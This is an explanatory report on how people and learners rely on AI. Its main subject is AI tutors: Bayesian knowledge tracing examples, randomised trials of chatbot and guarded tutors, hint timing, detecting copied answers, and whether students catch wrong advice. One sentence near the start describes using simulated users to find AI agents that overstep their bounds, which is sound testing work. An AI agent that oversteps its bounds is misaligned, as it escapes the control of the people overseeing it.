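These problems don't all bias results in the same direction, so no standard correction applies to simulator results. Danger might make people more careful, while rare errors probably make them less careful. Direct comparisons are mixed. What people and robots learned in the virtual workshop carried over to a real robot, though on the same task and within the same study. The table-clearing robot reduced interventions both online and with a real arm. But drivers took over much faster in some real cars than in simulators. It seems safer to rely on a simulator for the direction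 of an effect than for its size.

### Deciding whether to change a real system

Before acting on a simulator result, a designer should ask:

1. **Did real people take part?** If a program played them, the result can reveal faults in the AI and suggest what to test next, but it can't predict how people will react.
2. **Did decisions improve?** Higher trust alone is no reason to change anything.
3. **Did the AI fail as the real one does?** The errors should be of the same kind, about as hard to notice and, if possible, about as rare.
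4. **Was the comparison fair?** The other group should have had as much practice, time and information, apart from the feature being tested.
5. **Were the participants like the real users** in age, skill and experience?
6. **Has another team found the same thing,** preferably with a different task?
7. **What happens if the result is wrong?** A display that operators can ignore needs less evidence than a change that gives the AI more control.

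If the answers are good enough, the next step is a trial in real conditions with the existing safeguards still in place. A short trial without problems proves little, because operators who catch all of the first 50 real failures could still miss about 6 per cent in the long run.

By these standards, showing operators each drone's record is ready for a trial, because it improved real people's decisions and is easy to undo. Cross-training is worth trying on jobs where a mistake does little damage, such as wasting a screw, but it needs an independent test, with a robot that sometimes fails, before people use it around dangerous machinery. The comparison of five trust models gives no reason to replace one with another. Language models that simulate users are useful for finding agents that overstep, as long as fixed rules, rather than the models' own trust ratings, define what counts as overstepping.

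## Tutoring: when following the AI can defeat the purpose

A pupil who copies a correct answer from an AI tutor may learn nothing, yet the usual measures would count this as good reliance because the advice was right. A better measure for tutoring is how well pupils do later, without help, compared with similar pupils who never had the AI. In an invented example, pupils with an AI get 90 per cent of practice problems right but only 50 per cent of the questions in a test a week later, while pupils without it get 60 per cent and 65 per cent. The AI has raised practice scores by 30 points and lowered test scores by 15, so the tutor would seem very successful if judged only on practice.

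### Estimating what the learner knows

A tutor has to choose the next exercise long before any exam, so it estimates mastery from the answers it receives during practice. Bayesian knowledge tracing is one way to do this. It is a form of artificial trust that covers one skill at a time and uses four numbers:

- **Prior mastery** is the probability that the learner already has the skill.
- **Slip** is the chance that a learner with the skill gets a problem wrong anyway.
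- **Guess** is the chance that a learner without the skill gets it right.
- **Learning rate** is the chance that a learner without the skill picks it up by working on the problem.

Suppose a pupil's prior mastery of adding fractions is 0.40, with a slip of 0.10 and a guess of 0.20. If the pupil answers correctly, the probability of mastery becomes

(0.40 × 0.90) / (0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.20) = 0.75

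The tutor then allows for what the pupil may have learned from the problem. With a learning rate of 0.15, the estimate rises to

0.75 + (1 − 0.75) × 0.15 = 0.79

A wrong answer would have lowered it to 0.08, or 0.22 after the same allowance for learning.

Now suppose that the pupil can copy the answer from the AI's hint, so that pupils without the skill are also right 90 per cent of the time. The calculation becomes

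(0.40 × 0.90) / (0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.90) = 0.40

When a pupil copies a correct answer without reading, the answer gives the tutor no evidence of what the pupil knows. Adding the learning rate to the tutor's estimate of the pupil's knowledge would also be a mistake, because the pupil has hardly practised.

A tutor that ignores copying will therefore over-trust the pupil. One copied answer raises its estimate from 0.40 to 0.79, and a second raises it to 0.95. If the tutor moves pupils on at 0.95, this pupil goes on to harder fractions after copying two answers.

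### Better practice, worse exams

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested two AI tutors with nearly 1,000 pupils at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a maths topic, then pupils practised and took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to practise with their notes and textbook alone, with a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, or with a guarded version of it. The guarded tutor had instructions to give hints but never the full solution. Teachers had also supplied it with the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes. These are the average scores, adjusted for differences between the groups:

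| | Practice | Exam |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28% | 32% |
| Plain chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Guarded tutor | 65% | 32% |

Practice scores were 48 per cent higher with the plain chatbot than without AI, but exam scores were 17 per cent lower. The guarded tutor more than doubled practice scores and made no significant difference to exam scores. It prevented the drop in exam scores, but as *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) points out, that isn't evidence that pupils learned more from it than from a textbook.

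Pupils copying answers from the plain chatbot explains the harm better than pupils learning wrong methods from it, even though it gave the right answer only about half the time. Their most common message to it was "What is the answer?" An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, tests whether wrong methods misled pupils. If they had, pupils should have done especially badly on exam problems that matched the ones the chatbot got wrong, but the researchers found no evidence of that. During practice, pupils also lost about as many marks to the chatbot's arithmetic slips as to its faulty reasoning, though they should have been able to spot bad arithmetic.

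More accurate AI would not solve the problem. Later models have mostly overcome ChatGPT's early weaknesses in maths, according to *LLAMA LIMA*, a review of research on AI and maths learning (Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues, 2026). A pupil who copies from a better model gets better marks on practice work, which makes copying more tempting and harder to notice.

Pupils with the plain chatbot did not notice that they had learned less, and those with the guarded tutor thought they had done better in the exam than they had. Asking either group whether the tutor was helping would therefore have produced the wrong answer.

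### Trials in which AI improved learning

Other trials have found gains. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google and the education company Eedi, reports a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British schools. Pupils who got the first question on a maths topic wrong received either a pre-written hint or a chat with a tutor. The tutor was either a human or LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching. A human checked every LearnLM message before it was sent.

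| | Right on second try at the same question | Right on first question of the next topic |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM, checked by a human | 93.0% | 66.2% |

LearnLM's lead over the pre-written hint was 28 points on the question pupils had just discussed and 10 points on the next topic. The 10-point lead is the better guide to learning, and it is still a good result. LearnLM's lead over human tutors is less certain, because the true difference could plausibly range from 1 point in the tutors' favour to 12 points in LearnLM's.

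Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, tested an ordinary chatbot with no guardrails. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half could use AI. Everyone then took a test without AI, and those who had been allowed to use it earlier scored 7.2 percentage points higher (0.28 standard deviations). A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead (0.21 standard deviations), though a difference that large could arise by chance about 7 per cent of the time.

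Some students in the AI group broke the rules during the first test. Excluding those who admitted it cuts the immediate gain to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules in the second test, so the smaller gain a week later is in some ways more trustworthy.

Two more trials appeared in September 2026. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) compared an AI tutoring platform with pupils' usual revision for GCSE science, which pupils in England take at about 16. Pupils assigned to the platform scored 0.33 standard deviations higher, but 31 per cent of those who took the first test missed the second, and more of them came from the comparison group. The true benefit is larger than 0.33 if the weaker pupils in that group dropped out, and smaller if the stronger ones did. *StudentBench* (2026) gave people an hour of AI tutoring, an hour of human tutoring or no tutoring for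 the GRE, an admissions test for graduate courses, and found equivalent gains from AI and human tutors. Neither kind of tutor saw the final test in advance, so they couldn't coach people on its questions.

Researchers who have averaged such results get different answers. Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 earlier trials and found a gain of 0.19 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29), enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. Strohmaier and colleagues reviewed 37 studies of maths learning and found a gain of 0.52 (November 2026 edition). Mahmoud (2026), in *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education*, describes a third analysis, of science and technology subjects, in which the average gain disappeared after a correction for publication bias, journals' tendency to print positive results. In April 2026, a journal's editors retracted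 a much-cited meta-analysis that had reported large benefits from ChatGPT.

The estimate of 0.19 is the most relevant here, because all 14 trials compared students who had used AI with students who had not, and tested them without it. But the average is little help to someone designing a tutor, because the results range from a 17 per cent loss to large gains. It is more useful to look at what the AI did in each trial.

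### When to hint and when to hold back

The guarded tutor in Turkey worked from written instructions, which amount to a simple procedure:

1. Ask pupils to show their work and say where they are stuck, and give no help until they have.
2. If they have made a mistake, point it out and explain why it is wrong.
3. Start with the smallest useful hint, and give more only if they still struggle.
4. Never give the full solution, even if they ask for it.
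5. If they produce the right answer without guidance, confirm it and ask them to explain it.

One problem asked for the equation of the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. For pupils who had made no progress, the first step was to ask what they knew about the slopes of parallel lines. The question reminded them of the idea they needed but left them to find the slope, write the equation and simplify it.

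Hints are no longer hard to produce. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, an experiment with 274 people, maths help written by ChatGPT led to a learning gain of 17 per cent, compared with under 2 per cent for no help. The gain from help written by human tutors was not significantly different from ChatGPT's. Deciding when to give a hint is harder, because the same hint can help one pupil and deprive another of useful practice.

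Knowledge tracing can help with the timing. Suppose that solving a problem alone is worth 2 units of learning, solving it after a hint is worth 1, and failing is worth nothing. If a hint guarantees success, the tutor should offer one before the pupil starts only if the chance of success alone is below one half. For the pupil with mastery of 0.40, that chance is

0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.48

so a hint is just worthwhile. At a mastery of 0.79 the chance is 0.75, and the tutor should let the pupil try first. With these invented values, hints before the first attempt should stop once mastery passes 0.43. Where there is time, the tutor can always let pupils try first and help only if they fail.

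A rule like this also handles fading, the gradual withdrawal of help as skill grows. *Do AI tutors empower or enslave learners?* (Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) describes fading as part of scaffolding, a long-established teaching method that aims to get students solving complex problems alone. A tutor might begin with a worked example, then give a hint about the next step, then ask a general question, and finally offer no help. If the pupil fails at one stage, the tutor returns to the previous one. Only answers given without hints should count fully towards mastery, or the tutor will withdraw help because of correct answers that depended on it.

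The tutor should also check the skill again later. The basic form of knowledge tracing assumes that nobody forgets, but in Contractor and Reyes' experiment, students without AI scored 57 per cent on the day and 50 per cent a week later.

Holding back answers does not always improve learning. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that randomly assigned some learners to be steered towards using the same AI as a tutor rather than a source of answers. The steering raised later test scores in four experiments, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In another, a tutor designed to guide learners taught programming no better than ordinary ChatGPT. In the sixth, written advice on using the AI well stopped some students from pasting in questions but did not improve exam results. As Contractor and Reyes describe them, none of the experiments isolated the effect of fading, or gradually withdrawing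 help, so the case for it rests mainly on older research into teaching.

An experiment in Berlin, which they also summarise, gives a reason not to delay help as a general rule. University students read economics textbook excerpts with an AI tutor that was available either throughout or only after ten minutes of reading alone. Exam scores rose by 0.34 standard deviations with full access and by a statistically insignificant 0.13 with delayed access. The delay may have done less good here because the students were reading, and an explanation of a confusing paragraph can't be copied into an exercise as an answer. Withholding help makes most sense when the AI would otherwise do the work the learner is supposed to do.

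### Skill, patience and preference

The right amount of questioning also depends on the learner. In the British trial, the human tutors changed about a quarter of LearnLM's messages, and 44 per cent of those changes were to the pace. LearnLM kept prompting pupils to reflect after they had lost patience. One tutor described a child who, when prompted to dig deeper into a correct answer, replied in effect that they knew what they were doing and asked if they could go.

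The child may have been right. The last rule in the Turkish tutor's instructions is to ask for an explanation when a pupil gets the right answer without guidance. This makes sense when the pupil's mastery is doubtful, but it wastes the time of a pupil who has just solved three similar problems unaided. A tutor could ask for explanations only when its estimate of the pupil's mastery is low or the answer followed a hint.

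An AI tutor can reasonably follow a learner's preferences on examples, tone and whether to explain with a diagram or in words, but they are a poor guide to how much of the work it should do for the learner. Favero and colleagues cite a study in which students learned more in classes that made them work actively than in smooth lectures, but felt that they had learned less. A tutor that adapted to its pupils' ratings would drift towards smooth explanations that they liked but learned less from.

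Weak learners can benefit from only so much struggle, though. Mahmoud describes research on beginning programmers in which stronger students could ignore poor AI suggestions, while struggling students followed them further off course. A clear worked example may be better for someone who knows little about a subject than a series of questions they can't answer.

### Spotting learners who click through hints

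When a tutor gives stronger hints on request, a pupil can keep asking until the last hint gives almost everything away. The simplest clue that this is happening is how quickly the pupil opens the hints. Nobody reads a 40-word hint in one second, so a pupil who opens three such hints within four seconds and then types the answer probably hasn't tried to understand them.

Suppose that one in five pupils without the skill clicks through hints and copies. Of those who do, 70 per cent spend under two seconds on each hint, compared with 5 per cent of the rest. If such a pupil spends under two seconds, the chance that they are copying is

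(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.78

The tutor can account for this in knowledge tracing by raising the guess rate. A pupil without the skill now has a 0.78 × 0.90 + 0.22 × 0.20 = 0.74 chance of being right, so a correct answer raises the mastery estimate from 0.40 to only 0.45 instead of 0.75. This calculation leaves out the possibility that pupils who already have the skill skip hints because they don't need them.

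The content of pupils' messages is another clue. Bastani and colleagues grouped messages by meaning and counted a conversation as superficial if the pupil ever just repeated the question or asked for the answer. Most conversations with the plain chatbot were superficial. With the guarded tutor, pupils increasingly offered their own attempts or asked for specific help. In another experiment that Contractor and Reyes summarise, people who asked an AI for hints scored 0.29 standard deviations higher on later problems without help than people who asked for answers. The people who asked for hints may have been more able or more motivated to begin with, so asking for answers is a useful warning sign, but it may not have caused the lower scores.

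A tutor that suspects copying should check before it accuses anyone. The fairest check is a similar problem with different numbers and no hints. A pupil who can solve it loses only a minute, and a failed attempt shows the tutor where to start helping. The tutor can also ask the pupil to give the next step in their own words before it offers another hint. These checks can't detect a pupil using a second chatbot on a phone, so mastery estimates based on homework need to be checked with occasional supervised tests.

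### Whether learners and teachers catch wrong advice

Copying the AI's answers is a problem even when they are always right. When the AI is wrong, learners also have to notice the error, often in a subject they have just started learning. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (Zheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) analysed 315 conversations in which 182 university students used ChatGPT for quizzes in maths, science, economics and public health in autumn 2023. A language model labelled whether ChatGPT's advice in each conversation was correct and whether the student followed it.

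Students followed the advice in 133 of the 259 conversations where it was correct (51 per cent) and in 30 of the 56 where it was wrong (54 per cent). On these figures, they were no better than chance at telling correct advice from wrong.

Good advice also helped them less than one might expect. When ChatGPT's answer was correct and relevant, students who followed it got the quiz question right half the time, and those who ignored it got it right 43 per cent of the time. One student asked for the formula that relates heat to entropy and received the correct one, but didn't know how to use it. The student divided by 20 where the answer required 293, apparently using a temperature in Celsius instead of kelvin.

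The labels may not be fully reliable. Students who followed wrong advice got the right answer 17 times out of 30, more often than those who followed good advice, which suggests that some of the "wrong" advice was partly right or that some labels were mistaken. The model's labels matched those of human experts in somewhat more than 85 per cent of the cases used to check it. The students were also new to ChatGPT, and nearly half used it for only one question.

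Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people from an online panel to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. Praise counted as effective mainly when it was for specific effort rather than ability. On most of the examples, participants had advice from an AI that was right 80 per cent of the time.

| Share of wrong judgements | Tutors | Laypeople |
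|---|---|---|
| AI wrong, advice hidden | 52% | 54% |
| AI wrong, advice shown | 70% | 80% |
| AI right, advice hidden | 25% | 22% |
| AI right, advice shown | 18% | 11% |

The examples that the AI got wrong were hard for people too, so its advice doesn't account for most of the 70 and 80 per cent. Its bad advice raised the tutors' error rate by about 18 percentage points and the laypeople's by about 26. The tutors resisted bad advice somewhat better but also rejected more good advice, and overall they were slightly less accurate than the laypeople. Neither group matched the AI's accuracy of 80 per cent. Written reasons made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong.

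These tutors were 22 years old on average, and experienced teachers might do better. Still, the result matters for any school that plans to have staff check an AI tutor's messages. In the British trial, supervisors approved three-quarters of LearnLM's messages unchanged, but their approval alone would be weak evidence that the messages were good. A later review of all the tutors' edits found only five factual errors in 3,617 messages. That is more reassuring, but the review would not have caught errors the tutors let through.

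Schools can teach this kind of checking. Mahmoud recommends giving students AI output that is correct, obviously wrong, subtly wrong, or correct for the wrong reason, along with independent ways to test it. People calibrate their trust poorly without quick feedback, and these exercises also provide it, so students don't have to wait for the AI to make a real mistake.

### Trusting people more but asking the AI

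Better judgement of AI answers may not change how often students use them. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* reports interviews with eight computer science graduate students as they compared explanations of electrical engineering from human and AI sources. The students said they turned to AI more than to teaching assistants, even though they considered teaching assistants more knowledgeable and reliable and described AI as prone to inventing facts and weak at maths.

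The reason was mostly embarrassment. Asking a teaching assistant meant bothering someone and perhaps looking stupid, while the AI was private and always available. One student said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option." Another knew that the AI made mistakes but could check them without anyone watching, and admitted to using it more than was probably wise.

The study included only eight students from one field, so it can't show how common this is, and the researchers recorded what students said about their reliance rather than observing it. A much larger survey, *Conversational AI as a Catalyst for Informal Learning* (Terzimehić, Bühler and Kasneci, 2025), is at least consistent with what they said. Of 776 people recruited online, 88 per cent used chatbots to learn. Distrust of chatbots' accuracy was a main reason for not using them, but for those who did use them, the convenience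 of personal help on demand outweighed such doubts.

If the interviews are right, the trust-adjusting methods described earlier would not help these students. A message that lowers their trust in the AI would repeat what they already believe and leave them just as reluctant to ask a person for help. The paper suggests that the AI should tell students when many others find the same idea confusing, help them write a question for a teaching assistant, and offer anonymous ways to ask it. These changes would reduce the embarrassment that the students said was stopping them.

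The paper also proposes that an AI could become less accessible when repeated use suggests that a student is avoiding people. That seems riskier, because at two in the morning the alternative to the AI is often no help at all, and a student who is already afraid of looking stupid may give up.

### The case that the fears are overstated

There is a reasonable case that worries about over-reliance in education have gone too far. The average effect of AI in randomised trials is positive. In Contractor and Reyes' experiment, students had a chatbot that would have written the whole essay for them, but 61 per cent of those who used it asked only for explanations and similar help, and 9 per cent used it purely to do the work. Zheng and colleagues concluded that their students did not over-rely on ChatGPT, because they failed more often after ignoring good advice (46 conversations) than after following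 bad advice (13). People had similar fears about calculators.

The counts from the quiz study don't support that conclusion. Students used the AI less than they might have, but they did not use it selectively. ChatGPT was right in more than four out of five conversations, so students had far fewer chances to follow bad advice than good advice, but when its advice was wrong, they still followed it slightly more than half the time.

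In Contractor and Reyes' experiment, how students used the AI seems to have mattered a good deal. Those who had it do the work submitted essays rated 1.5 standard deviations higher than essays by students without AI. A week later, writing alone, they had lost the entire advantage. There were probably only half a dozen of them, and they chose how to use the AI, so this is suggestive at best. But the same pattern appeared in Turkey, where the researchers assigned the chatbot at random and the loss was clear.

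The experiment's conditions also favoured learning. Students sat in a supervised room, had nothing else to do for 35 minutes and earned more for doing well. At home, a student who finishes in ten minutes can do something else. For this reason, Contractor and Reyes say their result does not mean that widespread use of AI will raise learning overall. They cite a study of Chinese secondary pupils in which the exam losses from AI were concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest. AI users who took as long as other pupils scored the same. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), which draws on millions of records from a commercial maths platform, likewise links generative AI to less study time and less knowledge. It had no random assignment, so other changes since 2022 could explain part of the decline.

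Comparing chatbots to calculators is fair up to a point. Schools accepted calculators once they had decided which arithmetic pupils still needed to do by hand, and they kept some exams calculator-free to make sure pupils could do it. A chatbot can do nearly all of the work in nearly every school subject, so schools now have to make that decision for many more skills, one by one. On present evidence, schools that banned chatbots outright would lose real gains, especially for pupils who would otherwise have no tutor. Fears about chatbots are best founded when pupils practise unsupervised with a tool that gives them the answers, and get credit for finishing.
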